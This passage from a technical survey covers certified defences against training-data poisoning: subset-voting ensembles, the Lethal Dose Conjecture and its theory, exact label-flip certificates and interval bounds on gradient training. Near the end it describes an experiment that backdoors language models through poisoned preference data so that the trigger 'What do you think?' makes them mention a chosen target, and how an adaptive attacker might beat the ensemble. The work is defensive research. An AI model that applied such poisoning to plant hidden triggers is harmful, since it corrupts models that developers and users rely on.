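On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 raises the largest possible radius fivefold, but the median margin, as a share of the votes, shrinks ninefold, so the median radius falls from 9 to 5. The margin is small because the base models have low accuracy. Their average accuracy equals the average share of votes for the correct class, so with 250 models that class gets only 88 votes on average. The ensemble still classifies 55.7% of the images correctly because the other votes are split among nine wrong classes. The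 correct class can therefore win with much less than half of the total, though the radius is then small.

With 1,000 models, each trains on about five images per class and is right 23.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without an attack, so it has no median radius. It can still certify some of the images it gets right.

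The median certified radius penalizes inaccurate ensembles heavily, because a wrong prediction counts as a failure at every radius. If only 55.7% of predictions are right, nine in ten of those must be certified at a given radius for the median to reach it. The ranking changes for larger attacks. Wang and colleagues later measured certified accuracy at 20 insertions or deletions and found 19.4% with 50 models and 34.0% with 250. An ensemble of 50 cannot certify any prediction against more than 25 insertions or deletions, even if all its models agree. A defender therefore has to decide how large an attack to withstand before choosing the subset size.

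MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10. A base model trained on 50 images classifies 77.0% of digits correctly on MNIST, compared with 23.2% of images on CIFAR-10. Digits are simple shapes on a plain background, whereas photographs of the same kind of animal differ in pose, colour and surroundings. Going from 1,200 MNIST models to 3,000 leaves each model with about two images per digit, and the margin at the median falls by a factor of 2.2. The median radius still grows, from 448 to 509, because the number of models rises by a factor of 2.5. This gain is small for so many more models, which suggests that further splitting would soon reduce the radius.

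On GTSRB, doubling the number of models cuts the median radius from 20 to 4. Each model then trains on only 392 images, an average of nine for each of the 43 classes, and some signs have fewer. Levine and Feizi point out that the radius of 20 is still large relative to the size of a class. GTSRB has about 900 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so 20 changes equal 2.2% of a class on GTSRB, while 9 changes equal 0.2% on CIFAR-10.

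More subsets also take longer to train, even though the total amount of data stays the same, because every model has some fixed overhead. By Levine and Feizi's timings on a single graphics processor, the 50 models for CIFAR-10 take about 75 minutes in total and the 1,000 models take about 300. Training this many models is manageable for small image classifiers but a serious obstacle for language models. Large certificates require many subsets, although a few subsets may be enough to stop actual attacks.

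### Label flips and learned features

The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can only flip labels and the base models share features learned from the unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant gives these results, with the median radius in label flips:

| Dataset | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
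| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each model again has 50 labelled images, but its accuracy is 75.8% with the shared features, compared with 23.2% without them. With these features, the base model is only a linear classifier that attaches class names to groups of similar images. Going from 50 models to 1,000 lowers the ensemble's accuracy by less than two points and raises the median radius from 25 to 392. The radius can't exceed half the number of votes, so 25 is the maximum for 50 models.

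Learned features help less on MNIST, where a network can learn a good deal from 20 digits without them. With 3,000 models, they raise a base model's accuracy from 49.5% to 57.7% and the median radius from 509 to 645.

Levine and Feizi's ensemble for telling handwritten 1s from 7s trains each model on a single label, the smallest possible subset, and is certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. After clustering, one label is usually enough to tell which group is which digit, so the vote margin is still about 92% at *s* = 1. Every model applies the same two clusters, so every test image has the same certified radius. The earlier defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 2,000 flips on this task, with a certified accuracy below 70%.

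### Trusted data behind the features

All the label-flip results assume that the attacker cannot add, remove or alter images. A single inserted or altered image would enter the training data of the shared feature extractor and could change every vote, so the certificate would no longer hold. On CIFAR-10, a defender who accepts images from strangers can therefore rely on the median certificate of 9 insertions or deletions, but not on the median of 392 label flips.

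If the feature extractor was trained on other data, a certificate can cover insertions, deletions and modifications in the defender's own training set, because the extractor does not depend on that set. But the certificate assumes that nobody poisoned the extractor's training data. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classified CIFAR-10 images by a vote among the most similar training images. Measuring similarity with features from CLIP, a network trained in advance on other images, raised certified accuracy at 500 poisoned examples by 43.0%. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet, where strangers can also plant examples, so the higher figure is valid only if nobody poisoned that data.

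Computing features with a fixed formula avoids this problem because the formula is not trained, so an attacker cannot poison it. These features are usually less useful than those from a large trained network.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better features improve the certificate because a base model then needs fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate, and this limit also depends on how many examples are needed.

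The exact conjecture is about a single test input *x*₀ whose most likely label is *y*₀. The number *s*₀ is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts *y*₀ with at least a fixed probability, say 90%. The conjecture is that, against any learner trained on *n* examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce the probability of *y*₀ to that of a random guess by inserting and deleting, on average, at most a constant times *n*/*s*₀ examples.

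Intuitively, if one in every *s*₀ examples is poisoned, a random sample of *s*₀ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs *s*₀ clean examples has trouble finding them. Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for single test inputs because some inputs are harder than others. On MNIST, a 1 is usually easy to recognise, while a 6, an 8 and a 9 can look alike, so the lethal dose should differ between such inputs.

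Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds for a task in which inputs and labels correspond one to one. Suppose there are 1,000 symbols, each with its own name, and each training example shows a random symbol with its correct name. The learner can be sure of the name of a test symbol *x*₀ only if it has seen that symbol or can identify the name by elimination. By their bound, 90% accuracy requires at least 804 examples. About 2,300 are enough, because they include *x*₀ with 90% probability.

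The attacker picks a name that the learner rarely gives to *x*₀ and swaps it with the correct name throughout the training data. The proof assumes a learner with no built-in preference for any name, so swapping two names in the data also swaps them in its answers. After the attack, the learner gives the correct name as rarely as it used to give the other one. In a million training examples, the attacker must relabel about 2,000. With ten times as many symbols, the learner would need about ten times as many examples, and the attacker would need to relabel only a tenth as many.

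This task represents classification with perfect features, where the learner is told which inputs belong together but not their labels. Telling 1s from 7s after clustering is nearly the same task with two symbols. One label is almost enough to learn it, and the certificate covers 45.8% of the labels, not far below the 50% at which no vote could give the right answer.

In the opposite kind of task, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise. With *m* equally common inputs, it needs on the order of *m* examples to see *x*₀ at all. The attacker can remove every copy of *x*₀ with about *n*/*m* deletions, so the number of changes is again inversely proportional to the number of examples the learner needs.

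### The argument from total variation

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument about two distributions of training data. Let *U* be the actual distribution and *V* another plausible one under which *x*₀ has a different correct label. A learner that is right in both cases must be able to tell *U* from *V*. Let δ be the total variation distance between them. By the coupling lemma, one can draw an example from *U* and an example from *V* jointly so that the two differ with probability only δ.

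- If a learner gets *s* examples, the sample from *U* and the paired sample from *V* are identical with a probability of at least 1 − *s*δ. The learner cannot distinguish identical samples, so it needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples.
- An attacker can replace each of *n* examples from *U* with its partner from *V*. This changes δ*n* examples on average and produces exactly the kind of dataset that *V* would have produced. The learner then gives the answer that is correct for *V*.

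If the learner needs only about 1/δ examples, then *s*₀ is about 1/δ and the attack takes about *n*/*s*₀ changes, as conjectured. But 1/δ is only a lower bound on the number of examples it needs, and some tasks require far more.

### Better learners as better defences

Subset voting would come within a constant factor of the conjectured upper limit on the certified radius if the defender used the most data-efficient learner and trained each base model on *s*₀ examples. If 90% of the *n*/*s*₀ base models classify *x*₀ correctly, the margin is at least 0.8, which certifies a radius of about 0.4 *n*/*s*₀. The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation. If the conjecture is true, improving the radius by more than a constant factor would require learners that need less data.

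To show how much a better learner can help, Wang and colleagues retrained the base models of Deep Partition Aggregation with AutoAugment, a published collection of rules for creating altered copies of training images. The new base models matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of subsets until the new base models were only as accurate as the old ones. At a similar certified accuracy, the new ensembles withstood about twice as many insertions and deletions as the old ones on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

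The improvement came from the augmentation together with other changes to the training procedure, which also used a lower learning rate, processed 16 images at a time instead of 128, and made 600 or 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. One of the two sets of AutoAugment rules used for CIFAR-10 had been tuned on CIFAR-10 itself, so a strict certificate would have to treat the images used for tuning as trusted. The other set, tuned on ImageNet, also roughly doubled the robustness.

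The doubling follows from the formula at the start of this section, since training twice as many models with the same margin doubles the radius. The experiment therefore shows that data-efficient learners are valuable, but it does not test the conjectured limit on all defences.

### The nearest-neighbour defences

Nearest-neighbour classifiers seemed to be a counterexample. The *k*-nearest-neighbours method takes a majority vote among the labels of the *k* training examples most similar to the test input. Radius nearest neighbours takes the vote among all training examples within a fixed distance of the test input. Jia, Liu and colleagues point out that both methods already use a vote whose robustness can be certified. In the worst case, one poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, whereas in Deep Partition Aggregation a modified example can affect two base models.

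On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, radius nearest neighbours had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation. Some of this lead may come from certifying test images in groups, which the other two methods did not do.

If subset voting is nearly optimal, a defence that beats it by a wide margin must use a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues looked for that learner on CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour defences tolerated far more poisoned images than Deep Partition Aggregation when the defender accepted low accuracy. Those defences compared images by their histograms of oriented gradients, which use a fixed formula to summarise the directions of the edges in an image. Wang and colleagues gave the same features to Deep Partition Aggregation and used radius nearest neighbours as the base learner. A base model abstained if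 its subset contained no image within a chosen distance of the test image. The ensemble was then about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

This is convincing evidence that the difference on CIFAR-10 came from the features, not the method of voting. The result is less surprising given that radius nearest neighbours is itself a form of subset voting, in which each training example is a subset of one and either votes for its own label or abstains.

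### Noisy labels and later theory

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, count only the one-to-one task and the memorisation task as rigorous proofs of the conjecture. Wang and colleagues also present a third case, where the examples of each of *k* classes form a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. They show that a learner needs at least on the order of *k*/δ examples and that an attacker needs at most on the order of δ*n*/*k* changes, where δ measures how easily the two classes nearest to *x*₀ can be told apart. But they do not show that roughly *k*/δ examples are enough, which the conjecture also requires. This is easy to show in the other two tasks, because a learner that has seen *x*₀ knows the answer.

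The missing part matters because, with noisy labels, no single constant makes the conjecture true for every task. Suppose the training data consists of a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and the learner has to name the more likely side. The majority of 2,500 tosses is heads about 84% of the time. If that accuracy is good enough, *s*₀ is about 2,500 and *n*/*s*₀ is 400. But the full dataset contains about 510,000 heads, so an attacker has to turn 10,000 of them into tails to produce a tie. This is 25 times *n*/*s*₀, and the factor grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair.

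The intuition behind the conjecture fails here because one poisoned toss does not spoil a sample of 2,500. Heads lead by 50 in an average sample of that size, so the attacker has to change about 25 tosses to overturn the majority. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) also uses the fact that overturning a majority among *k* tosses typically takes about √*k* changes.

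The coin also shows that *s*₀ is not always the best subset size. Subsets of 2,500 tosses give 400 models, about 336 of which vote for heads, and a radius of about 136. Subsets of a single toss give a million models and a margin of only 2%, but a radius of 10,000. Very weak models can therefore produce a large certificate if they keep a small advantage over guessing when the data is split into such small subsets. On CIFAR-10 they lose that advantage, because a network learns too little from 50 photographs.

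Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who may replace a share η of the training data. They prove that if some rule in a class of prediction rules is always right, the best achievable error under targeted poisoning is proportional to *d*η. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures the richness of the class as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

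Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error proportional to *d*η by partitioning the data and taking a majority vote. The learner divides the data into about 7η*n* subsets of 1/(7η) examples each, so if 1% of the data may be poisoned, each subset has only about 14 examples. The attacker can affect at most one model in seven, so the vote is correct as long as more than 9/14 of the models, about 64%, were right before the attack. If the average error of a base model is ε, at most 2.8ε of the test inputs fail this condition. For the best learners, ε is proportional to *d*/*s*, which here equals 7*d*η, so the ensemble's error is also proportional to *d*η. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor on the hardest data, even if it makes random choices that the attacker cannot see.

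This result agrees with the conjecture's scaling. To keep the error below ε, the poisoned share must be at most about ε/*d*, and learning to the same accuracy from clean data takes about *d*/ε examples. The best defence therefore tolerates on the order of *n*/*s*₀ poisoned examples.

A deterministic vote is no longer good enough when even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues show that for any deterministic learner there is a data distribution on which an attacker can raise the learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule, using a share of poisoned data that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the labels are nearly fair coin flips, the best rule is wrong almost half the time, so the learner's error is close to 100%. A majority vote outputs the leading label however small its lead, so an attacker who reverses a tiny lead also reverses the answer.

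Chornomaz and colleagues solve this problem with a learner that picks a rule at random, giving exponentially higher probabilities to rules that make fewer mistakes on the training data. A few poisoned examples then change the probabilities only slightly. The learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by an amount on the order of √(*d*η), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better. This holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance. They also explain that training on a small random subset works for the coin but does not achieve this rate in general, because other learners may change their answer after only a few changes to a small subset.

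The scaling is again the same. An additional error of ε permits a poisoned share of about ε²/*d*, and learning from clean data with noisy labels takes about *d*/ε² examples. Later theory supports the conjecture for average error on the hardest data in a class, but the conjecture's stronger claim, about every individual task and test input, fails for the coin task.

### Objections from practice

Suya and colleagues consider the conjecture too pessimistic when attackers can only insert examples and want to lower overall accuracy. Such attackers must use the same set of poisoned examples against all test inputs. With 3% poisoned data, the strongest attacks they tested raised a linear classifier's error by less than 4 percentage points when telling 6s from 9s, but by more than 30 points when recognising spam in the Enron emails. Classes that were far apart and varied little internally were harder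 to attack.

What the attacker can insert also matters, but *s*₀ depends only on clean data and so does not reflect this. Suya and colleagues tested this on 1s and 7s by letting poisoned images have pixel values up to three times the normal maximum. The increase in error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, even though the clean data was unchanged. Real images cannot have such values, so the experiment only demonstrates the principle.

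They also object that *s*₀ is usually unknown and that the constant can make a large difference in practice. On CIFAR-10, for example, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data takes 10,000 flips and would mislead any learner without a built-in preference for either word. Levine and Feizi's best median certificate covers 392 flips. The conjecture treats this factor of 25 as a constant, so a defender cannot use it to estimate how much of the gap a better method might close.

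## Looseness from assuming that one changed example controls a model

Vote counting assumes that an attacker controls a base model's vote if the model's subset contains even one changed example. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the unit-cost assumption. Under this assumption, the defender does not have to analyse the base models, but the certified radius is usually too small.

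Many learners could have produced the same votes from the same subsets. Each learner's true radius is the largest number of changes that its prediction withstands, and vote counting gives the smallest radius among these learners. For random subsets, the lookup rule in the tightness theorem has this smallest radius. An ordinary classifier's radius may be much larger, because one wrong label among hundreds often leaves its answer unchanged. The bound can therefore be loose for the learner in use, even though it is tight when the learner is unknown.

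A black-box certificate uses only the votes, while a white-box certificate also uses information about how each base model depends on its data.

### A 4–1 vote

Suppose five models trained on disjoint subsets vote 4–1 for "spam", and the attacker can flip training labels. If flipping one label can change a model's vote, flipping two could turn the result into a 3–2 win for "harmless". Vote counting therefore certifies the result against only one flipped label.

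Now suppose each model takes a majority vote among the 15 emails in its subset that are most similar to the test email. For each of the four "spam" models, ten of these emails are labeled "spam" and five are labeled "harmless". Two flips leave the majority at 8–7, and a third reverses it. The attacker still has to change two models' votes, but this now takes six flips, so no five flips can change the ensemble's prediction.

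Hammoudeh and Lowd prove the general rule for two classes and an odd number of models. The defender finds how many changes it takes to switch the vote of each model that chose the winning class, adds up the smallest of these numbers, one for each vote that must switch to reverse the result, and subtracts one. In the example, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The attacker can target the weakest models, so a few fragile ones can cancel the benefit. If the four "spam" models needed 1, 1, 30 and 30 flips, the radius would again be 1.

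If changing a model's vote always takes at least *m* changes to its training data, the radius rises from *r** to at least *m*(*r** + 1) − 1, with any number of classes. In the earlier vote of 140 for "cat" and 60 for "dog", vote counting certifies 40 flips. A proof that no single flip changes any model's vote would raise this to 81. Doubling the radius by splitting the data further would usually reduce accuracy.

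### The cost of testing each model

It is difficult to prove how many changes are needed to alter a model's prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient general method that covers both insertions and deletions, so they proposed a brute-force method for deletions only. The defender trains a model on the whole subset, then trains it again with each example left out in turn. If all these models give the same prediction, no single deletion can change it.

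For a subset of 200 examples, this takes 201 training runs. Checking every pair of deletions as well takes 20,101 in total. The defender has to do this for every subset, but can reuse the trained models for all test inputs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method with fast learners, such as ridge regression, and only tried to prove that no single deletion could change a base model's prediction. On Spambase, which has about 4,100 training emails, they combined the method with overlapping subsets. This ensemble had better certified accuracy than ensembles that relied on vote counting when the data was divided into many subsets. The result supports their argument that examining the base models can achieve more than adding models, but the method takes too much computation for large neural networks.

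### EnsembleCert

Label flips are easier to analyse because the inputs stay fixed. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, uses this in EnsembleCert, a white-box certificate for ensembles trained on disjoint subsets. For each base model *i* and class *c*, EnsembleCert needs ρ(*i*, *c*), the fewest label flips in subset *i* that make the model vote for *c*. This is zero if the model already votes for *c*.

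An attacker who wants class *j* to win has to decide how each model should vote. If model *i* is to vote for *c*ᵢ, the cheapest attack solves this problem:

minimise Σ ρ(*i*, *c*ᵢ) over all models *i*, such that class *j* wins the vote.

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the choices are whole numbers. Solving it for each class *j* and subtracting one from the smallest result gives the certified radius. Even ten models and ten classes allow ten billion combinations of votes, so a direct search quickly becomes impossible.

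The first simplification is to require only that class *j* overtakes the original winner, even if a third class ends up ahead of both. This can underestimate the number of flips needed to make *j* win, but it does not change the minimum over all classes, because if a third class ends up winning, the same flips are a successful attack on behalf of that class.

For example, suppose that nine models cast five votes for "cat", three for "dog" and one for "frog", and that "cat" wins ties. Changing a "cat" model's vote to "dog" takes five flips, changing it to "frog" takes only two, and every other change of vote takes at least four. The attacker can put "dog" ahead of "cat" with the fewest flips by moving three "cat" models to "frog", which takes six. The vote is then two for "cat", three for "dog" and four for "frog", so "frog" wins. Making "dog" win outright would take seven flips, but the attacker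 only needs some class to replace "cat", so the minimum is six. The certified radius is therefore five, compared with one from vote counting.

The example also shows why the defender needs the numbers for every class. "Dog" is the runner-up, but the cheapest attack makes "frog" win.

The simplified problem is a version of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one picks exactly one item from each of several groups, subject to a limit on total weight. Here each base model is a group, and its items are the votes it could cast. Each item requires a certain number of flips and reduces the winner's lead over the rival by zero, one or two votes. At most three options per model matter: keeping its vote, switching to the rival, and, for models that voted for the winner, switching to whichever class requires the fewest flips.

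Dynamic programming can solve this. It takes the models one at a time and records the fewest changes needed for each possible reduction in the lead. The lead is never larger than the number of models *M*, so the work for each rival class grows only with *M*². On CIFAR-10, certifying one test image took about 5 seconds with 50 subsets and just under two minutes with 500, including the time to find the values of ρ.

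### ScaLabelCert and very wide networks

To find ρ(*i*, *c*), the defender has to know how a trained model would change if some of its training labels were different. This is very hard to calculate for an ordinary neural network, so ScaLabelCert, the second method in the same work, replaces the network with a limiting case in which each label's effect has a simple form.

The limiting case is a network with infinitely wide layers. Its behaviour depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For each parameter, one calculates how much a slight change in it would change the network's output for each of the two inputs, and multiplies the two results. The kernel is the sum of these products over all parameters, averaged over the parameters' random starting values. As the layers get wider, training the network becomes equivalent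 to an older and simpler method that uses this kernel, either a support vector machine or kernel regression, depending on the training loss.

For two classes with labels *y*ᵢ of +1 and −1, a support vector machine classifies a test input *t* by the sign of

Σ αᵢ *y*ᵢ *Q*(*t*, *i*),

where *Q*(*t*, *i*) is the kernel between the test input and training example *i*. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, each between 0 and a limit *C*. The weights normally depend on the labels, so a flip changes them too. LabelCert, the earlier method on which ScaLabelCert builds, therefore has to solve a problem that is NP-hard, and it works only for a few hundred labelled examples.

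Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this difficulty by choosing a small *C*. For each training example, they add up the absolute values of its kernel with all the training examples. If *C* times the largest of these sums is at most 1, raising any weight always improves the training objective, whatever the labels are. Every weight then reaches the limit *C*, and the prediction is the sign of Σ *y*ᵢ *Q*(*t*, *i*), which is a vote over the training labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the test input.

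To change the prediction with the fewest flips, the attacker now flips the labels that contribute most to it. Suppose that five training emails contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 to a score of 1.0 for "spam". Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker has to flip contributions that add up to more than half the score. The largest is only 0.4, but the two largest add up to 0.7, and flipping both lowers the score to −0.4. The model therefore withstands exactly one flip. Sorting the contributions is enough to find this number, even for tens of thousands of examples.

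Kernel regression works similarly. Its weights depend on the kernel and on a regularisation parameter λ, which limits how closely the model fits individual labels, but not on the labels themselves. Calculating the weights requires the kernel between all pairs of training examples, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset but little for small subsets.

With more than two classes, it is still possible to calculate exactly how many flips change a single model's prediction to any other class. But EnsembleCert needs the number for each particular class, which is again NP-hard to find, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound gives a valid certificate, and in their experiments the two bounds led to nearly the same radius for the ensemble.

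### What the better analysis gained

The experiments used Levine and Feizi's RotNet and SimCLR features. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with λ = 100 and ten subsets gave a median certified radius of 219 label flips. Vote counting can certify at most five flips with ten subsets, and its median was only 173 with 1,000 subsets.

This comparison holds the base learner fixed. Levine and Feizi's own base learner did much better with many subsets, as the last column shows:

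| Dataset | Few subsets, EnsembleCert | Many subsets, EnsembleCert | Many subsets, Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 subsets) | 173 (1,000 subsets) | 392 (1,000 subsets) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 subsets) | 82 (1,200 subsets) | 485 (1,200 subsets) |

EnsembleCert's medians cover only the images that the ensemble classifies correctly, while Levine and Feizi's cover all test images, which favours EnsembleCert. The 26.5% therefore shows that a strongly regularised learner does not need many subsets, but not that ten subsets are better than the best earlier ensemble at the median.

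The gain also depends on regularisation. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change a base model even if its subset was large. The unit-cost assumption was then nearly accurate, EnsembleCert improved little on vote counting, and the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of subsets. Somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5 the trend reversed, and adding subsets reduced the radius. For every kind of base model, the two certificates converged as the subsets became small, because one flip is often enough to change a model with very little data.

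For some learners, it was better not to split the data. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine trained on all 50,000 images still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's largest ensemble cannot certify more than 500 flips. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble had fallen to zero.

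Hammoudeh and Lowd had already explained this effect for nearest-neighbour models, and the models in ScaLabelCert are weighted versions of these. Suppose a model takes a majority vote among 1,111 similar emails, all labelled "spam". An attacker has to flip 556 labels to reverse the result. If the defender divides the emails among 11 models with 101 each, the attacker needs to flip only 51 labels in each of six models, or 306 in total. Splitting the data therefore weakens a learner that already takes a majority vote over its data, although it protects one that a single example can mislead.

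### Limits of the exact certificates

These results cover only label flips. EnsembleCert could also combine white-box certificates for attacks that alter inputs, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe finding efficient ones as an open challenge.

ScaLabelCert is exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the difference between a finite network's output and that of the support vector machine shrinks in proportion to ln(*w*)/√*w*, where *w* is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer. Going from a thousand units to a million reduces this factor only from 0.22 to 0.014. A certificate for the infinite network is not a proof for the finite one. A defender can avoid the problem by using the support vector machine or kernel regression itself as the classifier, but then loses any advantage an ordinary network would have. The network behind the CIFAR-10 results was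 also very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, so its ability to recognise images came mostly from the SimCLR features.

### Bounding the training process

Another group of methods certifies finite networks by following their training step by step. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Abstract Gradient Training, which can analyse a single network without an ensemble.

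A network usually learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error on them, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. Abstract Gradient Training keeps an interval for every parameter, which contains all the values that the parameter could have after any permitted attack:

1. Before training, each interval contains only the parameter's starting value.
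2. For each batch, calculate the smallest and largest update that each example could cause, given the current intervals and the changes the attacker may make.
3. Assume that the attacker has altered the examples that would do the most damage, up to the permitted number per batch, and widen the intervals accordingly.
4. After training, calculate the range of scores that the network could give each class for the test input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is certified.

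If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training program also has to clip the gradients, which limits how much any one example can contribute to an update.

Suppose a batch has 100 examples, each contributes a gradient between −1 and 1, and the learning rate, which scales each update, is 0.1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002. Over 500 steps, this alone could move the parameter by 1 in either direction. The intervals grow even faster in practice, because the gradients of the clean examples depend on the parameters, which are now uncertain. With batches of 10,000, the same replacement would move the parameter by at most 0.00002 per step.

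This is why useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also become looser as networks get deeper, partly because step 3 picks the most damaging examples separately for each parameter. No real attack could do the most damage to every parameter at once, but the intervals include that case, and the error carries over to the next step. The method is weaker for tasks with many classes because their usual training loss is hard to bound with intervals.

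Sosnin and colleagues used the method on a network that detects disease in retinal scans. They first trained the network without examples of one rare condition, then added those examples and trained only the last layer. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the rare condition. With about 600 flipped labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before the extra training. With more flipped labels, the certificate can't rule out that the extra training made the network less accurate.

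On MNIST, they found no setting in which Abstract Gradient Training certified more than Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 3,000 models under label flips. Its advantage is that it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become vacuous, ruling out nothing, after only a few training steps. In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert gave higher certified accuracy at every clipping level they tried.

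In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) obtained tighter intervals with mixed-integer programming, which handles yes-or-no choices exactly. They suggested combining their approach with ensembles, and EnsembleCert allows this. Mohgaonkar and colleagues raised the number of flips in each subset until the training bounds could no longer certify the base model, and used that number as a lower bound on ρ for every other class. On CIFAR-10, with a simple linear network as the base model, the ensemble's certified accuracy was substantially higher than with vote counting. The calculation was slow, so they tested only small numbers of subsets.

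*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by encoding the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test in a single optimisation problem. The solution is the worst possible attack, so it gives both the exact limit of the model's robustness and an example of how to exceed it. The method assumes fixed starting values and a fixed order of the training data. So far it has produced exact certificates only for small linear models, because the problem grows with every training step and is NP-hard in general.

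### An attack far beyond the certificate

Nobody can yet calculate the true radius of an ensemble of language models, but researchers can attack one and measure the effect. Ghitu and Wicker did this with preference data, in which each example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer is better. Developers use such data to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

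The attack altered about 10% of the examples so that the preferred answer mentioned a chosen target, such as Trump or Tesla. It was meant to make the model mention the target whenever a prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" Ghitu and Wicker trained one model on all the data. They also trained 20 models on disjoint subsets and had them vote on each successive piece of text. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the target appeared after the trigger than it did with a model trained on clean data.

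For the model OLMo-1B and the target "Trump", attack success fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.5% with the ensemble. The table gives this result and three others, at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random):

| Model | Target | Single, 0.25 | Ensemble, 0.25 | Single, 0.8 | Ensemble, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
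| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.5% | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.7% | 40.5% | 2.9% |

The ensemble reduced attack success for all four targets and all three models, at both temperatures. Vote counting cannot explain this, because with 20 models it can certify robustness to at most ten changes, and the experiment poisoned about a tenth of the examples in every subset. Under the assumption that one changed example controls a model, the attacker controls all 20 votes.

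The experiment does not show how much of the protection came from voting. Dividing the data did not lower the share of poisoned examples that each model saw. But to keep total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each model in the ensemble for only 250. Shorter training alone may make a model learn the trigger less well. Testing a single model after 250 steps would help separate the two effects.

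The result is good evidence that the ensemble resists this attack, but it proves nothing about the worst case. The attacker spread a standard set of poisoned examples over the data and did not adapt them to the ensemble. An attacker who knows how the defender divides the data could design examples for particular subsets, or aim for a different change in the output. Eleven well-chosen examples, each in a different subset, might control a majority of the models, and the failure of thousands of other examples does not rule this out.

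A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it gives an upper bound on the true radius, which must be smaller than the number of changes the attack used. A certificate gives a lower bound. A failed attack changes neither bound, however many examples it poisoned.

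## Looseness from certifying each test input separately

Certified accuracy would be too low even if every pointwise certificate were exact, because researchers calculate it as if the attacker could poison the data differently for each test input. A real attacker must choose one poisoned dataset, and the models trained on it classify all the inputs.

The difference lies in the order of two operations. Let *c*(*D′*, *x*) be 1 if the ensemble trained on *D′* classifies *x* correctly, and 0 otherwise. The pointwise count is

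average over *x* of [min over *D′* of *c*(*D′*, *x*)],

while the lowest accuracy that a real attacker can cause is

min over *D′* of [average over *x* of *c*(*D′*, *x*)].

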